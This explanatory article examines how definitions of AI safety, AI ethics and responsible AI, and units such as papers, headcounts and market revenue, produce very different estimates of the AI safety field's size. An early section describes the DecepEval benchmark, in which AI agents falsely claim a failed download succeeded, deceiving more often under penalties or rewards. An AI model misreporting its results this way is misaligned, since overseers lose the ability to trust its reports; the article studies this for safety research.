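# Fairness, AI ethics and responsible AI in estimates of the size of the AI safety field

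## AI safety, AI ethics and responsible AI, and what a size estimate counts

AI safety, AI ethics and responsible AI are overlapping names for work on the harms artificial intelligence (AI) can do. AI safety, in the narrow sense, is work to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. AI ethics is research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems in use. Responsible AI (RAI) is a broad term, common in companies and policy, for practices meant to make AI fair, private, explainable, secure, safe and lawful.

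Several groups have estimated the size of the AI safety field, and their estimates differ greatly. A narrow count includes only AI safety in the narrow sense, while a broad count adds some or all of fairness, ethics, privacy, explainability and responsible-AI compliance. Some estimates count people, while others count papers or dollars.

Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, calls the two terms "fuzzy around the edges". Roughly, on Häggström's account, AI ethics deals with the incremental effects of present-day AI, while AI safety puts more weight on the transformative consequences of future AI, including existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe).

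### A test, an audit and a procedure

AI safety in the narrow sense mainly concerns two kinds of harm, loss of control and large-scale misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Large-scale misuse includes using a model to help develop a biological weapon or to attack computer networks. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sort technical research into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as specified, monitoring and controlling them after release, and preparing society for the failures that happen anyway. They leave out policy research, but people who work on laws and institutions to prevent the same harms are also doing AI safety.

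A test for deception is a typical piece of technical safety work. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. In one example, an agent has to download a file, and the tool returns an error saying that the file does not exist. The agent is deceptive if it claims that the download succeeded instead of honestly reporting the failure. It has seen the error message, so ignorance cannot explain the false report.

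The researchers built 1,532 cases, each in two versions with the same facts, materials and tools. One version is neutral, and the other adds a possible inducement to deceive: a threatened penalty, a reward, weak checking, or a clash between goals. A separate language model reads the record of what the agent did in each run and labels it deceptive or not. The effect of the inducement is the share of deceptive runs in the second version minus the share in the neutral one.

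All nine models tested deceived more often under inducement. OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Sol did so in 2.2% of the neutral tool-use cases and 36.8% of the induced ones. The labels seem fairly dependable, since they agreed with the pooled judgment of human volunteers 97% of the time on a sample of 100 cases. The scenarios mostly involve office problems, such as a missed deadline or a disputed claim, so their link to catastrophe is indirect, through oversight. People will struggle to keep control of a capable system that hides its failures from them.

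The standard example of AI ethics work is an audit of a lending model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, gives the example of a bank that checks its credit-scoring models for unequal approval and error rates across demographic groups. The bank writes up the findings and corrects the models before using them.

An auditor needs both rates, as some invented numbers make clear. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the model approves 600 in each group. The approval rates are equal, at 60%. Now suppose that 600 applicants in the first group would have repaid, and the model approved 540 of them. It wrongly refused 60 out of 600, or 10%. In the second group 750 would have repaid and the model approved 570, so it wrongly refused 180 out of 750, or 24%. A creditworthy applicant from the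 second group is more than twice as likely to be turned away, and the approval rates give no hint of it. (A real audit is harder, because a bank never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid. The auditor has to estimate that part.)

Responsible AI covers both AI safety and AI ethics, as well as a good deal of administration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) use it as an umbrella term for technical and social efforts to develop and deploy AI safely, ethically and for society's benefit in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Stanford HAI divides it into fourteen dimensions, including privacy, environmental sustainability and safety.

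Much of the daily work consists of procedures. In an impact assessment, a company's staff write down, before releasing a system, what it is for, whom it could harm and how badly, and what they will do about it. Stanford HAI's example of accountability is a platform that names one person as owner of a high-risk recommendation system, sets thresholds for harm, records who may approve a release, and keeps procedures for investigating incidents and for notifying and compensating users. None of this requires writing a research paper, and the people who do it may be lawyers or risk managers who would not say they work in AI safety or AI ethics.

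### Bias, fairness, privacy and explainability

Four terms come up in nearly every dispute about what to count.

- **Bias** is a systematic tilt in a system's behavior that puts some individuals or groups at a disadvantage.
- **Fairness** is the protection of people from unjustified discrimination by such a system, with allowance for the context and the use. Stanford HAI defines bias and fairness together, as a single dimension.
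- **Privacy**, in the definition that Bengio and colleagues give, is a person's right to control how others access or process data about them.
- **Explainability** is the ability to give people an understandable reason for a system's output, such as telling a merchant why a fraud detector flagged a transaction.

Explainability is closely related to interpretability, which Bengio and colleagues define as the degree to which humans can understand the inner workings of a model. The merchant wants a reason that makes sense to a merchant, while an interpretability researcher may want to know which internal components produced the output, even if no customer ever asks. The two goals overlap, and so does the vocabulary. Engineers also use "bias" for one kind of numerical parameter inside a model, which has nothing to do with discrimination.

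### Where the two communities came from

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people as a threat to human survival. Bostrom argued that the possible outcomes are so extreme, in both directions, that research on alignment (getting a system to act in line with human intentions and values) has to come first. Yudkowsky went further, arguing that a superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, took up the cause and treated reducing existential risk as a moral priority.

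These were philosophical arguments, and an engineer could not do much with them directly. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned the worry into a research agenda with five problems:

- negative side effects, where a system does damage on the way to its goal because nobody told it what to leave alone;
- reward hacking, where it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring;
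- scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system when people cannot check everything it does;
- safe exploration, or how a system can try out new actions without doing something disastrous;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning good behavior in conditions that differ from the training data.

None of the five requires a superintelligence, so researchers could study them on the systems they had. Roytburg and Miller credit the agenda with leading to later work on alignment, interpretability and AI control (attempts to limit the harm a model can do).

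AI ethics grew out of different disciplines from AI safety. Roytburg and Miller name critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how society and technology shape each other. AI ethics researchers began with systems already in use and asked whom those systems disadvantaged. They studied bias in data and models, asked which people and institutions should answer for the resulting harm, and pressed for decisions that the people affected could understand. Safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to see a social system that carries old inequalities into software and to ask whose values the objective represented.

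The ethics community has had its own conferences since 2018, when the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) began. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 942 FAccT papers and 833 AIES papers by July 2025. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and its newest results often appear as blog posts or preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. This difference affects anyone who measures the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could take the ethics papers directly from the two conferences' proceedings, but for safety they had to extend an older collection by hand with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

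By April 2024, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype*, the meaning of "AI safety" had also widened beyond existential risk to include issues such as bias, a change that some people in the field welcomed and others criticized.

### The units of measurement

Even with a settled definition, an estimate needs a unit. Six are in common use.

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
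|---|---|---|
| Papers | Research output over a span of years | Unpublished research, advocacy, compliance work |
| Authors | People who signed at least one paper | How much of their time went into the subject |
| Full-time equivalents (FTEs) | Working time, where two people at half time make one FTE | People at organizations that the estimator did not list |
| Grants | Money that foundations and governments award | Work that companies pay for themselves |
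| Company budgets | What a firm spends on its own staff, tools and procedures | Work at universities and nonprofits |
| Vendor revenue | What buyers pay suppliers of responsible-AI products in a year | Work that the buyers' own employees do |

Research firms call their estimate of the last of these the market size.

The choice of unit can change which field looks larger. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified each by the keywords it contained. Slightly more papers were purely on ethics (2,959) than purely on safety (2,874). But among the 20,690 authors, more wrote only on safety (9,634) than only on ethics (7,264). Of all the authors, 4,564 had more than one paper in the collection.

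Adding the units together also wouldn't give a total for the field, because papers and dollars have no common measure and the same work is often counted in several units. If a foundation pays a researcher's salary for a year and the researcher writes four papers in that time, that year's work counts as one grant, one FTE, one author and four papers.

Dollar amounts can also overlap. According to MarketsandMarkets' market-research report *Responsible AI Market* (2026), large companies pay between $100,000 and $500,000 a year for a platform that helps them govern their AI systems. If a bank pays $300,000, that sum is counted in both the bank's responsible-AI budget and the vendor's revenue, so adding the two gives $600,000 when only $300,000 changed hands. The vendor then uses part of the money to pay its engineers, who may also be included in a headcount.

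The measures also cover different periods. An FTE figure describes a single point in time, a paper count accumulates over however many years the estimator includes, and revenue is counted year by year. A three-year grant may appear in full in the year of the award. An estimator could convert FTEs into money by assuming an average salary, though the result would depend heavily on that assumption, and there is no way to convert a software license into a number of papers.

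Published estimates of the field's size use several of these units. One 2025 estimate puts it at about 1,100 FTEs. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, counts about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. MarketsandMarkets estimates the responsible AI market at $1.92 billion in 2025.

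## How definitions place fairness, privacy and explainability inside or outside AI safety

Whether a fairness paper counts as AI safety research depends on the definition used, and published definitions differ. ETO includes most technical work on bias in safety. Stanford HAI treats safety as one of fourteen parts of responsible AI. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) separates safety from ethics and gives every paper exactly one label.

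### Safety with fairness inside it

There was no accepted definition of AI safety research, so ETO wrote one with analysts at CSET, its parent center at Georgetown. ETO counts a paper as AI safety research if its main aim is to make systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. The concern is that a system can do well in the laboratory but face different data, different demands or malicious inputs after release.

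The definition covers fairness through the phrase "intended functions". Developers rarely write down everything they intend, so ETO assumes, unless there is evidence otherwise, that nobody intends a system to do things a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, the makers of a self-driving car don't intend it to kill people, and the designers of a credit-scoring model don't intend it to discriminate illegally by race. A credit-scoring model that does discriminate this way is therefore malfunctioning, and research that finds or repairs the fault counts as safety research.

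The topics that ordinarily qualify are:

- robustness, including resistance to malicious inputs and to changes in the data;
- explainability;
- alignment with human values and intentions, and reward specification (getting a system to pursue the right goal even when its designers stated that goal badly);
- undesired bias in a system or in the data behind it;
- ways of implementing a specific, defined notion of fairness or ethics;
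- monitoring, control, and testing in the setting where people use the system;
- measures around the system, such as user training, developer practices and governance;
- systems that can work and coordinate with people.

Because of the words "specific, defined", an engineer who sets equal rates of wrongful refusal as the goal and builds a lending model that meets it is doing safety research by this standard, while a philosopher who argues that lenders should equalize something else is not. In ETO's own example, an article arguing that utilitarianism (judging acts by their consequences) is superior to duty-based ethics probably falls outside the definition, while an article on how to make AI systems follow utilitarian values probably falls inside.

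The definition excludes normative argument about fairness, most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, and work on producing training data responsibly, unless that work directly affects how the system behaves. It also excludes the use of AI to address problems in other fields, such as crime prevention. Side effects count only if they follow directly from what a deployed system does, so an article on how mass deployment might eventually destabilize some governments doesn't qualify. Public policy research is less likely to qualify because it is usually about changing other people's incentives and offers little guidance on how to build or deploy a system safely.

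Some of these exclusions apply to work on AI safety in the narrow sense. ETO ordinarily leaves out research agendas, a rule that, read literally, would exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It would probably also exclude a proposal for a licensing law to prevent AI catastrophes, as policy research. Removing the fairness papers from ETO's collection therefore wouldn't leave a complete count of the narrow field, because the collection already omits some of that work.

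To apply the definition at scale, CSET staff labeled a set of articles by hand, and ETO then wrote simple automatic rules to imitate their judgments, using keywords and clues such as the year of publication. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision, meaning that at least 74 of every 100 articles a rule picked out were correct. These rules were used to label a much larger training set, and a classifier trained on those labels was then run on all the English-language AI articles in the corpus.

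Keywords won't always separate an argument about fairness from an algorithm for fairness, because the two share a lot of vocabulary. ETO asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates and describes the definition as broad by design.

### Responsible AI with safety as one part

Stanford HAI arranges its fourteen dimensions in three layers.

| Layer | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| What a system should achieve | Validity and reliability; privacy; data stewardship; fairness and bias; transparency and auditability; explainability; autonomy and human agency; environmental sustainability; factuality and truthfulness |
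| How people manage its risks | Security; safety; robustness |
| Who answers for it | Accountability and liability; human oversight and contestability |

Safety here means specifying how a system normally behaves, analyzing what happens when it departs from that behavior, and managing the resulting risks to people, the environment, political systems and human rights. This resembles safety in conventional engineering, and the example given is an industrial control system that switches to manual control when sensor readings become too abnormal.

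This framework has no separate dimension for AI safety in the narrow sense. It puts misuse under security, along with cyber threats. Human oversight is in another layer, where the example is a job applicant who can ask a person to reconsider a screening tool's rejection. Research on loss of control could fit under safety, oversight or robustness, but none of those three definitions was written for it.

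Stanford HAI uses only four categories to count papers: fairness and bias, privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. Its team searched for keywords in papers from six conferences. People checked the papers that matched the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model checked the rest from their titles and abstracts. A paper can belong to several categories.

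The keywords for security and safety include "safety", "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), "cybersecurity" and "fraud detection". The published list doesn't include "alignment", "deception" or "scheming". Many alignment papers also use a word like "safety", but the search may miss those that don't. A paper that uses AI to catch credit-card fraud is a candidate, but ETO would normally reject it because it applies AI to another field's problem.

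### Safety and ethics as separate classes

Silva studied how AI research treats racial harm, and needed a boundary between safety and ethics to do it. A language model read the title and abstract of each paper from ten conferences and chose one of four classes:

- **AI ethics** covers harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody answers.
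- **AI safety** covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk.
- **Reliability and explainable AI** covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models.
- **General machine learning** takes everything else.

Silva supplied these classes rather than having the model discover them in the data, and calls them the study's main design decision. The safety definition is deliberately narrow because it follows leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities that oblige the companies to act. Most of these frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, but NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms of ordinary use.

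The reliability class keeps general improvements in robustness from inflating the safety total. It also holds work that both communities claim. Roytburg and Miller, whose papers came from overlapping conferences, put robustness and explainability inside safety. Silva's ethics labels agree closely with theirs, but the separate reliability class makes Silva's safety class narrower. The two studies' disagreement over what counts as safety therefore comes from the technical work between safety and ethics, and has little to do with fairness.

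Written rules settle many borderline cases, often according to the kind of system a paper studies. Research on robustness to adversarial inputs (inputs deliberately altered to cause errors) counts as reliability if it studies a narrow vision model and as safety if it studies a large language model or an agent. Research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless the paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models, for instance by testing guardrails.

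Several papers in the collection found that filters for toxic language, or alignment training itself, harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. Silva classifies these as ethics papers, although they describe a side effect of a safety technique. ETO would most likely accept them as safety research on undesired bias. Silva sees the separation of ethics from safety as a fault in the prevailing idea of safety, but concedes that the finding that research on race falls under ethics is partly a result of the classification rules. The study therefore also used measures that don't depend on how a paper is classified, such as the words an abstract uses to describe the harm.

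### Five papers under three schemes

Five invented papers make the differences easier to see.

1. An audit compares a bank's credit-scoring errors across demographic groups and finds more wrongful refusals in one of them.
2. A new training method gives differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. For any two datasets that differ in a single person's record, the probability of any outcome may differ by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where ε is a number that the designer chooses. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so an outsider who sees the result learns very little about whether a given person was in the data.
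3. A feature-attribution method scores how much each input contributed to a decision. For one refused loan, it might assign most of the weight to two missed payments and the rest to a low income.
4. A philosophical article argues that fairness in lending means equal rates of wrongful refusal and that equal approval rates are beside the point.
5. An evaluation tests language models for scheming, which is pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate.

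The table applies each scheme's published rules to them. An actual classifier could make other choices.

| Invented paper | ETO | Stanford HAI | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring audit | Safety, as undesired bias | Fairness and bias | Ethics |
| Differential-privacy method | Probably outside safety | Privacy | Ethics |
| Feature-attribution method | Safety, as explainability | Explainability | Reliability and explainable AI |
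| Argument about what fairness means | Outside safety | Fairness and bias | Ethics |
| Evaluation of scheming | Safety, as alignment | Safety | Safety |

Under ETO's rules, three of the five papers count as AI safety. Under each of the other two schemes, one does, although Stanford HAI would count all five as responsible AI. Anyone who quoted that five as the size of "AI safety" would be reporting the size of responsible AI instead.

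Stanford HAI could also count the paper on the loan audit more than once. "Discrimination" is a keyword for fairness, "audit" is one for transparency and explainability, and the plural "audits" is one for security and safety. If the abstract contained all three words and later checks kept the matches, the paper would count in all three categories.

### Interpretability, explainability and privacy

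Silva's rules divide interpretability and explainability among three classes. Research that gives general insight into how models reason or represent information belongs to safety, even if the researcher studied only a toy model. A method for explaining a narrow model's decisions after the fact belongs to reliability. An explanation meant for the people affected by a decision belongs to ethics.

Suppose that one laboratory writes three papers in a year, one for each class. It works out how a tiny neural network stores numbers, develops a way to rank the inputs behind any loan decision, and tests whether refused applicants can understand the ranking. Only the first paper counts as safety, even though the loan model is the one that can hurt somebody. This is presumably because insight into how networks work in general may carry over to the highly capable systems that the safety class is concerned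 with.

Stanford HAI lists "interpretability" and "explainability" together as transparency keywords. It counts an interpretability paper under security and safety only if the paper also contains one of that category's keywords. This makes a large difference when comparing its safety total, which mostly leaves interpretability out, with Silva's, where interpretability is the largest topic at about 35% of papers. ETO counts explainability as safety and doesn't separate it from interpretability, so its total doesn't have this problem.

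Definitions disagree even more about privacy. ETO excludes most privacy research and mentions it alongside the responsible production of training data. This grouping suggests that ETO excludes it because a private training method protects the people in the data, whether or not the finished system does its job well. Silva assigns privacy-preserving learning to ethics, but assigns attacks that extract training data from a large language model to safety. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists privacy as a subfield of technical AI safety, next to adversarial attacks and defenses, so narrower definitions can include privacy too.

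Machine unlearning, which removes something a model has learned, can serve both privacy and AI safety. A company may use it to delete a customer's data, and a safety researcher may use it to remove knowledge useful for weapons. Stanford HAI lists it as a privacy keyword, whereas Silva puts it in a group of safety topics called "capability control and unlearning".

### What a rule about focus does

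ETO and Silva both use a paper's main subject to decide whether it counts as AI safety. ETO's rule excludes articles about something else that only include a short impact assessment. It also excludes papers that are only indirectly relevant to safety, such as those about accuracy in general, even though a more accurate training method may make systems more robust.

Silva applies the test twice. The first reading assigns each paper a class, and a second, more detailed reading scores how central that class's concern is to the paper. A score of 1 means a side note, 2 means one goal among equals, and 3 means the main goal. Silva excludes papers that score 1. This removed nearly a third of the safety candidates and about a fifth of the ethics candidates, so it changed the ratio between the two fields as well as their sizes.

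A paper might present a lending model that is three percentage points more accurate than its predecessor and also narrows the gap in wrongful refusals between two groups. If the abstract mentions the gap only in its closing sentence, ETO would leave the paper out and Silva would score it 1, if it reached the second reading. If the researchers rewrote the abstract to present accuracy and fairness as joint goals, the paper would score 2 and stay in, even though the model and experiments were the same. Silva's classifier uses only titles and abstracts, so how researchers describe their work affects the count. Stanford HAI's method has no explicit rule about the main subject, and the word "discrimination" in either abstract would be enough to make the paper a candidate.

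Giving each paper a single class also hides work that belongs to both fields. Suppose that, of 100 papers, 40 are only about fairness, 40 are only about alignment, and 20 are equally about both. If a paper can belong to several categories, each field gets 60. The sum is 120, so a reader who knows there were 100 papers can tell that 20 were counted twice. If each paper gets one class, the sum is 100, and each field gets between 40 and 60 depending on how the classifier assigns the mixed papers. The totals then don't show that some papers were about both fields.

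ETO and Silva also treat doubtful papers in opposite ways. ETO tells its annotators to assume that an article with an unclear subject doesn't qualify. Silva keeps doubtful papers in the first reading, because the second reading can remove a paper included by mistake but can't recover one already excluded.

Judging how central a concern is to a paper is harder than judging whether it is present. Silva had a second language model repeat the work. The two models agreed closely on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics rather than neither, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.46 on whether the concern was central enough to keep the paper. That figure somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because most papers pass the test and kappa drops when one answer dominates; the raw agreement was 85%. A human reviewer sided with the study's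 own model in 29 of the 34 disagreements, but the reviewer was one of the study's authors.

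## Counts of research papers

Published counts of AI safety papers range from about 2,300 to roughly 56,000, partly because researchers define AI safety differently and partly because they searched very different sets of papers. ETO searched the whole English-language AI literature, while other researchers looked only at papers accepted by a few conferences.

### Searching the whole literature

ETO ran the classifier described above on the AI articles in its Merged Academic Corpus, which contains hundreds of millions of scholarly articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety articles for 2017–2022, and the next update reports about 45,000 for 2018–2023.

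| Period | Safety articles | Share with an author at an American organization | Number with such an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 (calculated) |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 (calculated) |
| 2019–2024 | roughly 56,000 (calculated) | 21% | 11,829 |

The total for 2019–2024 is calculated from a rounded share. The Research Almanac, the website where ETO keeps its current data, lists 11,829 safety articles with an American affiliation, or 21% of the total. Dividing 11,829 by 0.21 gives about 56,300. The unrounded share could be anywhere from 20.5% to 21.5%, so the total could be between about 55,000 and 57,700. The Chinese figures, 6,772 articles and 12%, give nearly the same total. Some articles have no affiliation data, and if ETO excluded them when calculating the shares, the real total is higher.

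The periods overlap, so adding the totals would count most articles more than once. Comparing them is also risky, because the American total fell by about 1,700 from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 when it should have risen. The later period replaces 2018 with 2024, and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The corpus, the classifier or the affiliation records most likely changed between updates. If so, some of the growth in the overall total may come from the same changes.

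Safety made up about 2% of all AI research in both of the first two updates. The number of safety articles had risen by half, but the rest of the literature had grown too. Semafor reported the 2% figure, and also that safety accounted for 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, but only 1% of Chinese papers. It said the researchers had chosen a broad definition, a detail that is easily lost when someone repeats only the percentage.

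ETO warns that its classifier sometimes produces false positives, articles it wrongly labels as safety research. These errors matter more because safety is a small part of the literature. If 40,000 out of 2 million AI articles were really about safety, a classifier might find 80% of them, which is 32,000, and wrongly flag 1% of the other 1.96 million, which is 19,600. It would then report 51,600 safety articles. That total would be 29% too high, and more than a third of the articles in it would not be about safety.

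The general relation is:

true number = number flagged × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the share of flagged articles that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant articles that the classifier flags. If both are 80%, the classifier wrongly flags as many articles as it misses, so the total is right even though a fifth of the flagged articles are irrelevant. ETO's 74% minimum for precision applied to each keyword rule separately, so it can't be used as the precision of the finished classifier.

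The collection includes fairness research. ETO named algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters of safety research, alongside data poisoning (tampering with training data to make a model learn the wrong thing) and explainable machine learning. ETO didn't give the number of fairness articles in either update, so a reader can't subtract them to get a narrower total.

ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a separate search for research on trustworthy AI. Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco searched for AI articles that used keywords from the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They then used the Map of Science, a CSET tool that groups papers into clusters by their citation links, and found 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the articles matched the search. Those clusters contained 29,858 articles from the preceding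 five years, many of them on privacy, explainability or robustness.

The total of about 30,000 includes every article in the 18 clusters, so the number about trustworthy AI could be well below it. If every cluster had only just reached the threshold, about 7,500 of the articles would have matched. However, the total leaves out relevant articles outside the clusters. ETO noted that its own safety count for five years was also about 30,000, but called this a very rough comparison. The two searches didn't necessarily find the same papers. For instance, privacy was prominent in the trustworthy-AI clusters, but the safety definition excludes most privacy research.

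### Counting at conferences

Conference counts are far smaller and have a clearer scope. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, covers six conferences: the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, the general AI conference AAAI, and the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), reported a rise from 992 papers in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. The 2026 edition reports 1,521 for 2025.

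A tracker released in July 2026 covers only the three machine-learning conferences and uses a narrower definition of safety. The table compares the two series.

| Year | Responsible-AI papers at six conferences | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety papers as a share of all those accepted at the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 489 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 644 | 31 | 0.7% |
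| 2022 | 696 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 992 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | no figure yet | 999 | 8.3% |

The responsible-AI series grew about 4.6-fold from 2019 to 2025, and most of that seems to be because the conferences themselves grew. The three machine-learning conferences accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, about 4.5 times as many. According to Stanford HAI, responsible AI's share of papers at the general conferences has stayed at around 8% since 2019, although its share at AAAI dropped from about 13% to 8% in the last year.

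The mix of topics has changed more than the share. In 2025 the search found 641 papers on security and safety, 462 on fairness and bias, 405 on transparency and explainability, and 248 on privacy and data governance. A paper can belong to several categories, so these counts add up to 1,756 although there were only 1,521 papers. In 2023, transparency and explainability was the largest category with 393 papers, and security and safety had 276.

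Stanford HAI finds its papers by keyword, and the results for two ethics conferences suggest that this method misses many relevant papers. FAccT and AIES exist to publish work on fairness, accountability and ethics, so one would expect nearly all of their papers to count as responsible AI, but the search picked out only 67% at FAccT and 55% at AIES. A study of how content moderators are paid, for example, might contain none of the keywords.

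American researchers contributed to 788 responsible-AI papers in 2024 and 394 in 2025, while Chinese researchers' count rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. But the American count fell by exactly half in one year, so I would not rule out a change in how the data were collected.

 

The tracker used a language model instead of keywords to classify all 55,794 papers that the three conferences had accepted since 2019. Based on title and abstract, the model sorted each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It placed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under safety, and three-quarters of those date from 2025 and 2026. The tracker's summary gives no total for the ethics-and-fairness class, although the underlying data are public.

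The tracker's definition of safety may account for part of the steep rise. It centers on frontier systems and misalignment, and few researchers were writing about either in 2019. Work from that time on fooling image classifiers could easily be classed as reliability, while a similar paper about a language model in 2026 would probably count as safety. But the definition alone can't explain a rise from 9 papers to 999.

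The tracker's 744 safety papers for 2025 also outnumber the 641 that Stanford HAI found on security and safety, even though the tracker covers half as many conferences and does not aim to cover fraud detection or ordinary cybersecurity. Much of the difference comes from the tracker's two largest topics, interpretability (657 papers over the whole period) and alignment training (457), neither of which is among the AI Index's safety keywords.

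Most of these papers come from outside the organizations that people usually associate with AI safety. The tracker checked each paper's affiliations and acknowledgments against a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. It found a match in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text it could obtain. The search misses some links, so the true number of matching papers is somewhat higher. A headcount that starts from a list of safety organizations would still miss many of the people who wrote these papers.

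### The claim that 1–3% of AI papers concern safety

People who argue that AI safety is neglected often say that only 1–3% of AI publications are about it. The claim comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short call for more safety research and regulation that *Science* published in May 2024. The article cites two sources for the range but doesn't explain how it was derived from them. One is ETO's Almanac, the origin of the 2% figure. The other is the CSET report *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), which put the share below 1%. Ashwin Acharya is an author of both the CSET report and the *Science* article.

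Toner and Acharya searched in four steps for technical research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system works out its goal from human behavior or feedback instead of following a fixed formula.

1. They drew up a list of keywords, such as "adversarial example", "explainability" and "inverse reinforcement learning".
2. They searched the Map of Science for clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. There were 42.
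3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to focus on safety.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and dropped any cluster where fewer than 40% of the papers looked relevant. Eight remained.

The eight clusters held 15,197 papers, of which 6,154 were in robustness clusters, 5,004 in interpretability and 4,039 in reward learning. This was about 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in all the AI clusters. Some of the 15,197 had little to do with safety, and applying the report's own estimates of each cluster's relevance leaves roughly 12,500, or about 0.7%. However, many relevant papers were probably in other clusters, and omitting them lowers the estimate.

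The three topics did not include fairness, bias or privacy, but the count still doesn't match AI safety in the narrow sense. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, such as a stop sign that a model misreads because of a few stickers. Much of the reward-learning research was about teaching robots by demonstration, and Toner and Acharya themselves considered it an awkward fit. They left a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI out of the total because it wasn't mainly technical, though they described it in an appendix. That cluster included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

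The 1–3% range therefore combines a count that excludes fairness with one that includes it. Neither source gives a global figure of 3%. The upper end may be a margin for error around 2%, which would be reasonable given how uncertain these counts are.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that about 2% of papers at top machine-learning venues were relevant to safety. This probably matches ETO's 2% only by coincidence, since ETO's figure covers the entire literature rather than a few selective conferences. The tracker's narrower definition gives 1.0% for 2022 and 1.5% for 2023 at three such conferences, so the claim was plausible when they made it. It no longer holds there, since the share was 6.1% in 2025 and higher in 2026. ETO's figure for the entire literature only runs to 2023.

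### Other languages, preprints and unpublished work

ETO's totals leave out articles that appeared only in Chinese. This may matter less than it seems, because Toner and Acharya found no additional clusters when they repeated some of their searches with Chinese translations of the keywords. They used an earlier version of the same corpus, which included a major Chinese academic database. They attributed the result to Chinese researchers either publishing this work in English or citing enough English-language research for the map to place them in the same clusters. The check was informal and covered three technical topics, so it provides little evidence about Chinese writing on AI ethics or regulation.

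Excluding preprints affects the conference counts most. The corpus Toner and Acharya used contained both preprints and published articles, but a conference count includes only papers that a conference has accepted. It omits rejected papers, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which leaves some of the most distinctive safety topics nearly absent. The tracker's 2,328 safety papers include nine on AI control and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior.

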